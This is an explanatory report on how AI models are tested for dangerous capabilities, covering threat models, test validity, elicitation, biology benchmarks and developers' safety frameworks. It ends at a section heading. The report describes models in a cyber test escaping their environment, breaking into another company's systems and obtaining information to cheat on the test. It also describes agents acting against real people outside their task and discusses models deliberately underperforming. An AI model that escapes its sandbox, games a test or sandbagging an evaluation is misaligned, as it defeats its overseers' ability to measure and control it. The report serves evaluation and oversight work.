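# Testing AI Models for Specific Harms: Validity, Private Test Questions and Outside Scrutiny

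## How AI models are tested for dangerous capabilities

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that would materially help someone cause serious harm, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into a computer network. Developers run these tests on their own models before release, and government institutes and a few non-profit organisations run others. Most of the models tested are large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Many now also work as agents, using software tools and carrying out long tasks with little supervision.

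CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from a Washington think tank, defines a capability as dangerous when it "materially weakens a constraint in a credible pathway to harm". An impressive skill may not meet that definition. Someone who uses a model to write propaganda at scale still needs an audience that trusts it, and someone who uses one to learn about uranium enrichment still needs centrifuges. How much the help matters depends on what the person already has. Evaluators therefore often begin with a threat model, which is an explicit account of who would cause a harm, by what steps, with what resources, and which step AI could make easier. A harm-specific evaluation takes its tasks from the difficult steps of one threat model.

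Alignment tests separately examine whether a model behaves as its developer and users intend. A model that follows instructions can still be dangerous if the user is malicious. Dangerous capabilities and misalignment sometimes occur together. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation had escaped their isolated test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. According to OpenAI's preliminary account, as reported by CSIS, the models obtained information there that helped them cheat on the test.

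### Four forms of test

Evaluators use four main types of test, alone or in combination. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, an account by the British government's AI Security Institute of its own testing methods, covers all four.

Question sets are the simplest tests. CSET's *AI Safety Evaluations*, an explainer from Georgetown University, compares them to a student's exam because the questions and the criteria for a good answer stay the same. A recent example is DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that Scale AI built with the US government's testing centre. One of the researchers gave the news site FedScoop the mild example of how to synthesise a protein, which could serve a good or bad purpose. Scale tested roughly 30 models on the set. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, accuracy was generally about 50%, and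 about 67% for the best model.

Computers can easily mark multiple-choice answers. Open-ended questions reveal more about what a model knows, but marking them requires a rubric, a list of what a full or partial answer must contain. The AI Security Institute uses language models to mark answers against rubrics that specialists wrote, and calibrates the automated marks against those of human experts. It warns against making strong claims from automated tests alone, because answering a list of questions does not resemble the way people use a model.

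In expert red-teaming, a specialist talks with the model to find out what it can do and where its safeguards fail. The specialist may follow the steps of a preset scenario or start from a broad goal, such as the institute's example, "make a lot of money", and see how far the model gets. Unlike a fixed list of questions, this method lets the specialist follow up on odd answers. However, it covers less, because experts' time is scarce and they usually try each scenario only once.

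The third form gives the model tools and a job to finish. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) had an agent build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The agent succeeded with one avoidable intervention by a person. Cybersecurity tests usually use a "capture the flag" format, in which the agent must find a piece of text hidden in a target computer system and is scored automatically on whether it does. Larger exercises simulate a whole company network. Making tests more realistic can also create risks. When the AI Security Institute gave agents internet access during a cyber evaluation, as a real attacker would have, some of them acted against real people outside their task. The institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests. According to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*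 (2026), it could resume most evaluation work around the start of October, after tightening its controls.

Uplift studies compare how well people do a task with an AI model and without it, usually by assigning participants to the two groups at random, as in a drug trial. A harmless example would be giving half of a group of programmers an AI assistant and timing everyone on the same tasks. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 practitioners about 16 such studies and found sample sizes from under 20 participants to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110. They call the term "uplift study" a misnomer because some studies find no improvement. Three of the 16 studies were unlikely to be published, for proprietary or security reasons.

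Because some forms of testing take far more resources than others, the AI Security Institute has piloted testing models in stages. Automated tests come first and take a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting. If the results are worrying, testers spend another week or two trying harder to draw out the model's abilities, with some probing by experts. Full red-teaming, and sometimes an uplift study, follows only if concern remains, and can last several weeks. The institute considers it an open scientific question how well the automated tests can substitute for the more intensive ones. If the automated tests missed a dangerous capability, the later tests would not be run.

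### What turns a score into a finding

A model's raw score depends heavily on elicitation, the effort evaluators make to draw out its best performance. Evaluators reword prompts, adjust settings, train the model further on similar tasks, or get around the safeguards that make it refuse. They often ask the developer for a "helpful-only" version, which hasn't been trained to decline harmful requests. The aim is to approach what a determined user could achieve, and the AI Security Institute says it is still a long way from being able to claim that it has. Elicitation can also inflate a result if evaluators tune their methods on the same tasks they later use for the test. The standard precaution is to use separate sets of tasks for tuning and testing.

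The harness, which many evaluators call scaffolding, is the software around the model during a test. It supplies tools and memory, feeds results back and lets the model retry after an error. A score therefore measures the model with a particular harness and budget. In December 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that two OpenAI models had taken control of a simulated company network in every completed run. The median run of the faster model, GPT-6.2 Astra, lasted 15.4 hours and cost $168. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the institute had switched off the models' safeguards, and it noted that better scaffolding, a larger budget or a human guide might improve the results further.

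Evaluators need a baseline to judge whether 60% is a high score, and they usually use the performance of people on the same tasks. The threat model determines who those people should be. Evaluators test novices if the worry is that a novice might succeed, and experts if the worry is that the model could replace one. Baseline scores also depend on whether participants may search the internet, how long they have, and whether they have any reason to try hard. Evaluators can also use another model as a baseline, which shows change over time but is less useful for judging what the ability means.

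A capability threshold is the level of ability at which a developer is supposed to act. Developers' published safety policies include if-then commitments, under which the company applies certain safeguards if a model reaches a certain level in, say, cyberattack. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's project at Tsinghua University, gives the example of Anthropic, which kept its Mythos model from general release over cybersecurity concerns. It is easier to show that a model has crossed a threshold than that it remains below one, because one success can show that the model has an ability, while a failure may only mean that the evaluators did not elicit it. According to Zhang, Anthropic acknowledged in February 2026 that even after extensive evaluations it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately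 resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction.

### Who runs the tests and who relies on them

Much of the testing takes place inside the companies that build the models. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes how OpenAI and Google DeepMind both combine automated tests for breadth with human specialists for depth.

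Governments have their own testers, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, which was founded in November 2023 and is part of the science and technology department. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that the institute has no legal power to make companies share their models. In September 2026 the White House asked developers to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had finished their reviews, and access resumed after 17 days. The institute also wrote Inspect, free evaluation software that several other national institutes and independent evaluators use.

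The British institute's American counterpart is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Until recently it was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI); the new name uses President Trump's preferred term for AI. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported in November that the center had no permanent leader, no longer published its research and received $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget. Later that month, the center requested comments on a draft guide to uplift studies, announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

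Among the non-profits, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) tests models that are not yet public, and SecureBio specialises in biology. These third-party evaluators negotiate their terms with the developers. SecureBio disclosed that OpenAI had agreed to give it five business days to test the Astra model before release but gave it four, as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports. An independent evaluation often needs at least 20, according to a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted. Auditors instead check a developer's claims against evidence that the public cannot see.

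Developers are the most immediate users of the results. They test a model, fix what they can, test again and then decide whether to release it. Regulators also rely on the results. Paskov and colleagues note that the European Union's AI Act requires evaluations of the most advanced models, and that state laws in New York and California provide for public reporting of safety evaluations. According to NPR, none of these laws requires a developer to bring in an outside evaluator, though the European act recommends it.

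Everyone else mostly depends on the model report, also called a system card or model card, which a developer usually publishes alongside a new model. It describes the model's abilities, safeguards and test results, though it may include little detail about how the testers obtained those results. Some outside evaluators also publish full reports. Even a reader who had every detail could not be sure how far a result holds outside the test conditions.

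### An imaginary test, from threat model to score

In an imaginary case, a developer wants to know whether its new model would help a small group make a biological weapon. Its advisers picture a group with one trained biologist, a modest laboratory and nobody to ask when an experiment fails. They think this group would most likely get stuck on troubleshooting. Their full account amounts to a list of obstacles ranked by difficulty, with notes on how people have overcome them, so the developer keeps it private. It tells the public only that it tests whether the model helps "moderately skilled actors".

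Specialists then write 120 troubleshooting questions, with an answer key and a rubric for each. Because experiments with a real pathogen would be dangerous, the questions are about a harmless organism that requires similar techniques. This is a proxy task, and its value depends on how closely the harmless work resembles the dangerous work. The public learns the topic and the number of questions, but the developer keeps the questions, answer key, rubrics and argument for the proxy private.

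Twenty working biologists take the test, and their median score is 66 out of 120, or 55%. Before testing the model, the developer decides that a score above that median will trigger stronger safeguards. The developer publishes the baseline and the rule, but not how it found the biologists, how long they had or what it paid them.

The next step is elicitation. Engineers connect a helpful-only version of the model to a search tool and spend two weeks improving the prompts on a separate set of practice questions. They keep the most effective prompts private because these might also work for other people, and they treat parts of the harness as a trade secret. The model then answers 72 of the real questions correctly. A second model marks the answers, and two specialists check its marking by re-marking a sample of 30. The answers and the cases where the specialists disagreed with the second model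 stay private.

The model report covers all this in one line: the model scored 60% on a biology troubleshooting test, above an expert baseline of 55%, and the company has applied its stronger safeguards. If an outside organisation had run the test, it would probably have kept the questions from the developer too. The AI Security Institute, for example, wants guarantees that companies will not log its tests, and it does not share its full methods with them.

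The developer could instead have used questions from an ordinary university biology exam and published them all. Anyone with access to the model could then have repeated the test and disputed the marking, but the score would have been little help in judging whether this group could get past a failed experiment. Questions about the point where the group would stall make the result more informative. They also make the test more hazardous to publish, because readers could learn which steps are hard from the questions and how to get past them from the answers. Outsiders can hardly check a test that the developer cannot publish. The central conflict in harm-specific testing is that a more specific test is often more informative, but also more hazardous to publish and harder to check.

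## What makes a test of a specific harm valid

A test of one specific harm is more informative than a general exam only if its designers have identified the right obstacle to causing that harm and their questions measure the ability to overcome it. Designers get the obstacle from the threat model. The questions are valid if they measure the right ability, a concept AI evaluators borrowed from psychological testing.

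### The parts of a threat model

A full threat model specifies the harm, the actor, the actor's resources, the steps involved and the bottleneck, which is the step where the actor would most likely fail.

Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, build a threat model for an imaginary official who must decide whether to allow an AI system's release. The official worries that software developers with no security training could use it to attack critical infrastructure, but is concerned only with the next year, one state, and insiders who work at the sites they would attack. Each of these choices shortens the list of things to test. A state without nuclear plants, for example, needs no nuclear scenario. The insiders can already program and know the target, so help with either would make little difference. But they may not know how to move between computers on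 a network while running malicious code, so Gekker and colleagues choose that as the ability to test. They set the danger threshold at code that spreads through the network and does damage, such as wiping a server, in 10% of attempts. They suggest running the test against security products that meet the state's standard for infrastructure operators.

CSIS compares an actor's path to causing harm to climbing a ladder toward a gate. The rungs are the actor's expertise, money, materials and access, and the gate is the point at which the harm becomes feasible for that actor. The gate's height represents how hard that point is to reach, not how severe the harm would be. A state starts with many rungs in place and a novice with few, so the same AI model can bring the state to the gate while leaving the novice far below it. CSIS asks evaluators to report which actor they have in mind, which bottleneck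 the model eases, what human work and physical constraints remain, and whether the same ability would help defenders.

Some researchers estimate risk numerically. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) breaks the risk from one type of attack into the number of actors, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that the steps succeed, and the damage from a success. Experts first estimate these figures for attackers with little or no help from AI, then estimate how they would change if a model reached a certain benchmark score. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes how to use repeated random sampling to combine experts' ranges for such figures into a range for the overall risk. These methods still rely on expert judgment to link a test score to real attacks.

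A hypothetical example shows why the bottleneck matters. Suppose an attack has four steps, and an attacker who reaches any given step has a 90% chance of completing it, except for one hard step where the chance is only 5%. The whole attack then succeeds about 3.6% of the time. If AI makes success at one of the easy steps certain, that rises to about 4%. If AI instead raises the chance of completing the hard step to 50%, the attack succeeds about 36% of the time.

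### Construct, content and external validity

Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures the ability it is said to measure. If a test is meant to show whether a model can discover new software flaws, but the flaw in the test program is already public, the model may remember it from training or look it up online. A pass is then weak evidence that the model can discover new flaws. Gekker and colleagues describe a model that was supposed to extract hidden text from a file. It wrote out a command and the correct result without opening the file, because the challenge had been in its training data. A test with better construct validity would use a newly written program with an unpublished flaw, and would give the model no easier way to get the hidden text than finding that flaw.

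*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes two ways construct validity can fail. A test may cover only the part of a job that AI makes easier, or its scores may rise for an irrelevant reason, such as the fluency of the answers. The rubric for grading studies in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) gives its best mark for construct validity only when researchers have addressed other explanations for the results, such as memorisation, and separated the ability being tested from similar ones.

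*Measurement Without Validity* (2026) describes content validity as whether a test covers the full scope of an ability or only an easily measured part. Several groups have tested models' hacking ability with challenges from CSAW, a long-running cybersecurity competition. Some of these challenges involve finding a way through a maze or a tree of coded values, which is ordinary computer science with little connection to attacking anything. A set of tasks with stronger content validity would cover different types of software flaw, programming languages and attack settings. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of biology tasks for AI agents, applies the same principle by recommending tasks that correspond to the individual steps of a pathway to harm.

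External validity is how well a result holds in the real conditions it is meant to apply to. Gekker and colleagues point to evaluations that ran without internet access for safety reasons, although most real attackers would be online. Their proposal to test against security products in current use has more external validity. Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, adds that a test can be valid for people but not for AI systems. A person who passes a written exam in network security can usually do some of the practical work too, but evaluators can't assume the same of a language model.

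Improving one kind of validity can damage another. Cutting off internet access helps construct validity by stopping a model from looking up the answer, but it also removes a tool that a real attacker would have. Keeping tests offline also reduces the risk that agents will harm people outside the test. Evaluators have to choose which loss matters least for the decision the test will inform.

### Why the score should track the bottleneck

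The argument for harm-specific tests starts from the premise that serious harms require certain steps. Someone attacking a company's network, for example, has to get in, reach the valuable machines and do something there. The premise is hard to dispute for any one route to a harm, but there may be many routes.

The next premise is that AI adds to the risk where it removes a bottleneck. The four-step example supports this only for the chance that a single attempt succeeds. AI could also increase the number of attempts. A model that writes scam emails no better than a competent fraudster can still write a million of them. For this reason, Gekker and colleagues advise testing abilities that let an attacker work at a much larger scale, as well as bottlenecks and the hardest parts of the work. The premise holds if "bottleneck" includes shortages of time and labour as well as skill.

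Finally, on this argument, a score informs a decision only if it tracks the bottleneck, meaning what the actor cannot already do. If a model gains 20 points by improving at something the actor could already do, that gain is no reason for an official to restrict it. The scoring method should also depend on the threat model. Suppose a model completes 90% of an attack and fails at the last step. A pass/fail score would be zero, which might be appropriate if the worry is a model acting alone. If the worry is a human attacker who could complete the last step, partial marks for each stage would be more useful. Gekker and colleagues describe a cybersecurity benchmark that reports both kinds of score.

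If these premises hold, a test of the bottleneck is the better basis for a decision about that harm. But the conclusion depends on how accurate the threat model is, and evaluators cannot tell from any score whether they chose the right bottleneck.

### Ruling danger out and ruling it in

Evaluators draw two kinds of conclusions from test results, and each needs different evidence. They "rule out" a danger when they conclude from a failed test that the model lacks the dangerous ability, and "rule in" a danger when they conclude from a pass that the model has it.

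In an inability argument, a developer claims that a model is safe because it is too weak to cause the harm, so testing must rule out that ability. *Safety Cases* (2024) sets out the argument's premises. Specialists must find the strategies that a malicious user could pursue, and must be about as good at finding them as malicious users are. They must also design proxy tasks that any model capable of those strategies would pass. The model must fail these tasks even after further training on them, and that training must reliably bring out whatever ability it has.

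*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) singles out the assumption that a model must be able to do the proxy task in order to do the dangerous one. Unless that is true, failure at the proxy is not reassuring. For example, a burglar who can't pick locks may still get in through an open window. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) requires only that performance on the proxy correlate with the dangerous ability. Correlation is easier to show, but some models could fail such a proxy and still be dangerous.

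Testers must also do enough to draw out what a model can do. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), Barnett and Thiergart give the example of GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model that at first exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows, a common kind of memory error, in a cybersecurity benchmark. After another team built a better harness, the same model exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% with several. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that tests can establish a lower bound on what a model can do but not an upper bound.

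For misuse, it may be enough for evaluators to get more out of the model than attackers could, even without establishing an absolute upper bound on what it can do. Evaluators have an advantage if they can use a helpful-only version and train the model further, but they lose much of it if someone steals the model or the developer publishes it. Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators can probably outdo amateurs but may not match a state with large resources and its own specialists.

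Passing a test is alarming only if people or models without the dangerous ability would rarely pass it. Many harmless models can do well on an exam that rewards general knowledge, so passing such an exam is weak evidence that a model is dangerous.

We can calculate the size of the effect with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 10% chance that a model has the dangerous ability before any test. A model with the ability passes a general exam 95% of the time, and a specific test equally often. A model without it passes the general exam 60% of the time and the specific test 20% of the time.

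If 100 of 1,000 such models have the ability, 95 of them pass the specific test, and so do 180 of the other 900. A model that passes therefore has about a 35% chance (95 out of 275) of having the ability. Of the 725 models that fail, only five have it, or about 0.7%. On the general exam, 95 of the 635 models that pass have the ability, as do five of the 365 that fail. The last row of the table shows the results if poor elicitation lets only half the capable models pass the specific test.

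| Test | Capable models that pass | Other models that pass | Chance of danger after a pass | Chance of danger after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General exam | 95% | 60% | 15% | 1.4% |
| Specific test | 95% | 20% | 35% | 0.7% |
| Specific test, poor elicitation | 50% | 20% | 22% | 6.5% |

In this example, the specific test is most useful when a model passes. A failure on either test is reassuring, and the general exam rules out the danger almost as well as the specific test if capable models pass it 95% of the time. With poor elicitation, a failure only lowers the estimated chance that the model is dangerous from 10% to 6.5%. The result would be the same if elicitation were perfect but half the capable models could cause the harm by a route that the test missed. Proxy validity and elicitation therefore both matter because they affect the share of dangerous models that would fail the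 test.

Even a model that passes the specific test is more likely to be harmless than dangerous. A developer might still apply safeguards at a 35% chance of danger if the harm would be grave and the safeguards cheap. In practice, the pass rates are hard to estimate because this requires a group of models whose dangerous abilities are already known.

Developers have sometimes acted because they couldn't rule out a danger, without claiming to have confirmed it. According to Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Anthropic applied stronger protections when it released Claude Opus 4 in 2025 because it could not clearly rule out that the model had reached the level of concern for weapons of mass destruction. OpenAI likewise announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "critical" cyber ability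 in its forthcoming Astra model. Anthropic calls the range between safe and dangerous a "zone of ambiguity", according to *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, which proposes warning levels within that range based on how far a model has reduced particular bottlenecks.

### Objections

A harm-specific test covers only the routes its designers thought of. Barnett and Thiergart argue that evaluators can justify confidence in a model's safety only if they have considered every route an attacker could find. They think this may be possible for misuse by people, with enough help from specialists, but hard where the attacker is a state. Gekker and colleagues recommend revising threat models repeatedly and using overlapping tests, so that one mistaken assumption does less damage. A written threat model also gives reviewers something to criticise, which a general exam does not.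 This is a reasonable defence of harm-specific tests, but a model's failure to complete a harmful task is still evidence about the routes tested and can't show that the model is safe overall.

The objection becomes harder to answer when developers use current tests to judge future models. They look for precursor abilities, which are supposed to appear before the dangerous ones and leave time to stop training. Barnett and Thiergart point out that no method can predict how long the gap between the two will be, or whether there will be one. The precursor and the dangerous ability could appear together if the same improvement produced both.

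Another objection is that threat models usually list human bottlenecks, such as a lack of skill, patience or staff, which may not hold back a model acting on its own. CSIS treats the Hugging Face break-in as an early case of this. By OpenAI's preliminary account, the models exploited a previously unknown vulnerability, gave themselves greater privileges and moved across systems. In CSIS's terms, they climbed much of the ladder without a human attacker.

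When testing an autonomous model, evaluators can treat the model itself as the actor in the threat model. Its resources are then its tools, permissions and computing time, and its bottlenecks are the barriers and monitoring around it. This makes the tests more relevant, but it is still hard to draw out the model's full abilities. For misuse, evaluators only need to do this better than human attackers would. For an autonomous model, they would have to get close to the limit of what it can do, and the model might deliberately underperform. It might also find a method that no person would use and that doesn't require the tested skill. Barnett and Thiergart see no clear way to justify assuming that tests come close to an autonomous model's limit or that it would need the tested skill to cause harm. The case for ruling out harm with specific tests is therefore considerably stronger for misuse.

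Supporters of general capability measures object, more practically, that anyone can rerun a public exam. If abilities in different subjects rise together, scores on that exam might predict a dangerous ability about as well as a secret test would. They might even give some warning of routes to harm that nobody had foreseen.

*Safetywashing* (2024) offers a way to examine part of this claim. The method combines each model's results on several general benchmarks into one capability score, using the dimension along which the models differ most. It then measures how closely the ranking of models by that score matches their ranking on a more specialised benchmark. If the two rankings are nearly identical, the specialised benchmark adds little information about which models are ahead.

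These correlations can mislead when they come from only a few models. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) compared 20 models' results on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, with their results on R-Judge, a benchmark on which models judge whether records of AI agents' actions are safe. MMLU scores had a correlation of 0.71 with an R-Judge measure that gave equal weight to safe and unsafe records. Their correlation with the share of safe records that models recognised as safe was 0.85 among the first nine models, but only 0.16 among all 20. R-Judge tests judgment about safety rather than a dangerous ability, so this is only indirect evidence about tests for weapons or hacking. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) found a related problem with economic benchmarks, where tests of how scores fit together gave different results from tests of what the scores predict.

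Even a stable, high correlation between scores on the general exam and the specific test wouldn't settle when to apply safeguards, because it wouldn't show which exam score corresponds to the point where a model can overcome a bottleneck. Finding that point requires running the specific test on at least some models. The correlation could also change if a developer trained a model much more heavily in one field. CSIS argues that abilities have developed unevenly, with cybersecurity ahead of other fields because training favours skills that are easy to check, such as coding.

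General exams may still be good first screens, since a model's failure on one can be nearly as reassuring as its failure on a specific test. A sharp rise in general scores could also tell evaluators when to run more expensive tests. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) recommends using several kinds of measure, each with a stated purpose, and describes dangerous-capability tests as relevant to policy even when their results don't follow general averages. A developer deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold for one harm would still need a test of that harm.

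### Threat models in developers' safety frameworks

Developers accept in principle that their tests should rest on threat models. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, describes repeated threat modelling as the foundation of capability assessment. Most companies' published safety frameworks give outsiders little way to check whether those threat models are sound.

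*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 companies' frameworks with risk-management practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. On risk modelling, Meta scored 41%, xAI scored 31%, and the rest scored between 4% and 29%. Only Meta and xAI published concrete threat scenarios or causal pathways. No company published estimates of how likely or severe its modelled scenarios were, and none had a process for finding entirely new kinds of risk.

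Stelling and colleagues credited only Anthropic with mentioning outside validation of threat models, and that mention was about protecting the model itself against theft, not about the company's main categories of harm. The scores reflect what companies had put in writing, so a company with good private practices could score badly. Anthropic's score is also based on a version of its policy that it replaced in February 2026.

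Some company policies also omit elicitation. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that seven of 12 addressed it. A policy can therefore describe a plausible route to harm and a threshold for acting without explaining how hard the company will try to find out whether the model has crossed that threshold.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires a risk to be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what already exists, and either sudden or irreversible before the company tracks it. Biological and chemical, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement capabilities met the criteria. OpenAI was still developing threat models for other risks, including nuclear and radiological risks and models that copy themselves. Requiring risks to be measurable is convenient for testing, but a serious risk may be hard to measure because nobody yet understands how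 it would unfold.

OpenAI mainly describes internal checks on these judgments. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, oversees the process and recommends safeguards. In August 2026 the company said it was rewriting the framework, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. By November it had introduced safety cases, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). The Safety Advisory Group may review the company's decisions about whether its protections are sufficient, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee those decisions.

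Google DeepMind (2025) says its process includes identifying risks, analysing a model's capabilities and explicitly deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The company updated its framework in April 2026, but according to an outside commentary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the framework still relied on internal judgment with limited external accountability.

According to the blogger thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic now publishes periodic Risk Reports, which are to include threat models and the evidence for its conclusions. The company's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also has a section on external review of these reports, so an outside reviewer could challenge a threat model as well as a test score. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, which analyzes the February 2026 version of the policy, welcomed the reports but found that they still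 relied largely on what the company chose to report about itself.

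## Tests of help with biological weapons

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) describes making a biological weapon as a series of stages, from an idea, through repeated rounds of design, building and testing, to release. Someone could fail at any stage for lack of knowledge, practical skill, materials or equipment. Written questions can cheaply test whether an AI model has the knowledge. Researchers have to put people in a laboratory to find out whether a model can make up for a lack of skill, and they have rarely done so.

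Epoch AI reviewed the biological tests of eight AI companies in June 2025. Question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. The three most common sets were WMDP, LAB-Bench and the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT). WMDP covers hazardous subjects with questions like those in a science quiz, while LAB-Bench covers practical laboratory work that isn't especially dangerous. VCT combines a hazardous subject with practical problems, and Epoch AI considered it substantially more informative about real risk than the other two.

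### Hazardous knowledge in textbook form

Researchers at the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI, SecureBio and several universities released the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) in March 2024. The test has 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, including 1,520 on biology, though Epoch AI puts the biology count at 1,273. Specialists first wrote threat models for each field, then questions that an attacker might need to answer.

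Li and colleagues wanted anyone to be able to use their questions, so they had to leave out anything that would help an attacker. They asked about topics close to the hazardous knowledge rather than the knowledge itself. Some questions cover facts a person would need to learn first, and others cover related facts or single components of a larger task. They left out some areas of biology entirely because they could not list them publicly. Experts then flagged questions they considered sensitive, and Li and colleagues removed them. Two more specialists checked each biology and chemistry question, and lawyers helped review the set against US export controls.

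The researchers removed 122 sensitive biology questions, about one for every 12 they published. This made the test less specific, because the removed questions were the closest to the harm. They kept the 122 as a private set, which let them check how much specificity the published test had lost. They tested two freely available models on both sets, before and after using a technique called unlearning to remove hazardous knowledge from the models. Each time, the models' accuracy was similar on the public and private questions.

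The public questions therefore seem to be a fair substitute for the private ones as a measure of knowledge, though results from only two models are weak evidence for this. Both sets used the same format, so comparing them cannot show whether either measures the ability to build a weapon.

When WMDP came out, OpenAI's GPT-4 answered 81.6% of its biology questions correctly, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. By June 2025, Epoch AI considered the test largely saturated, meaning that the best models scored so close to the maximum that the test was hardly useful for comparing them. The human baseline in Epoch AI's comparison comes from a later study.

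A model that scores low on WMDP probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker. A high score is harder to interpret. Li and colleagues point out that a model may know the facts without being able to combine them into a series of steps. It may also have memorised the answers, since many questions came from open-access papers that were probably in its training data. The leading models now score highly, so WMDP no longer provides much reassurance about them.

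### General laboratory work

FutureHouse, a research organisation, released LAB-Bench in 2024 to measure how useful AI systems could be to working biologists. Its multiple-choice questions are public and cover reading papers and figures, searching databases, handling genetic sequences, planning experiments and finding mistakes in laboratory instructions. In *LABBench2*, Laurent, Bou and colleagues (2026) report that the mistake-finding questions were very difficult for models at first. Models have since outscored people on the experiment-planning questions, although the original study gave caveats about its human baseline. Epoch AI considered LAB-Bench largely saturated.

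Epoch AI also doubted that the mistake-finding questions measure anything that would hold an attacker back. The question writers put errors into published instructions. Real mistakes may look quite different, and an attacker could look up the correct version.

LABBench2, which is also public, has more than 1,900 tasks and addresses some of these weaknesses. Models have to write their own answers, often after finding the right paper or reading a long document. For the 125 troubleshooting tasks, specialists took the instructions for an experiment, changed a detail such as a temperature so that the experiment would clearly fail, and described the failed result. Some of the original instructions had never been published. The model must name a single cause, because models otherwise tend to suggest several changes at once.

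Accuracy on LABBench2 was 26% to 46% lower than on LAB-Bench, depending on the model. Laurent and colleagues attribute the drop to the more realistic tasks and the open answers, which suggests that multiple choice had inflated the original scores. But LABBench2 doesn't test work on biological weapons any more directly than LAB-Bench did. Its new tasks cover subjects such as patents and clinical trials, so a developer could learn that its model had become a better research assistant without learning much about misuse.

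### Practical problems in virology

SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test covers something closer to a step where an attacker might get stuck. Its questions describe problems in complex laboratory work with viruses, often with an image, and ask what to do about them. Many depend on tacit knowledge, which people pick up through practice and seldom write down. The question writers tried to make them impossible to answer by searching the internet. SecureBio has published a description of the test but not the questions.

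Expert virologists scored an average of 22.1% on questions in their own sub-areas of expertise. They had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use anything, including the internet, except language models and help from colleagues. The score looks low partly because of how the test is marked. Each question has four to ten statements, and the person must identify every correct one, according to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026). If a virologist had a 75% chance of judging each of five statements correctly, and the judgments were independent, the chance of getting all five right would be only about 24%. An average of 22.1% is therefore compatible with considerable expertise.

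In 2025 OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of the virologists, even on questions in their own specialities. That June, Epoch AI considered the other two question sets largely saturated, but not yet VCT. A co-author of a later laboratory trial wrote for METR (2026) that until recently companies could cite models doing worse than experts as a reason to rule out risk. They could no longer do so once models were ahead of experts on most biology question sets.

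It is much less clear what the high scores mean for an untrained attacker. An expert wrote each VCT question and worked out which details matter. A beginner would have to notice something had gone wrong, describe it well enough for the model to help, recognise a bad answer and fix the problem by hand.

### Novices working at a computer

Zhang and colleagues tested whether novices could get this help from models on tasks done outside the lab. They recruited 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments and gave them tasks from eight test sets, including VCT and LAB-Bench. Ten people without a science background alternated between using AI models and using only the internet. The other 47, who had studied science or engineering and could program, did longer computer tasks under just one of these conditions. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

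Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They beat the experts on three of the four test sets that had expert baselines. Most participants (89.6%) reported little difficulty getting the information they needed despite the models' safeguards.

The effect is large, but ten people supplied the answers on the written question sets. A few participants also found LAB-Bench questions online. Zhang and colleagues asked them not to look at the answers and trusted that they had complied. The models often did better alone than the novices did with their help, so a novice who copied a model's answers would have scored well. Much of the improvement may therefore come from the models, with little added by the novices. Scores earned by copying are a poor guide to what would happen in a laboratory, where the person has to carry out the instructions.

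### Written plans for an attack

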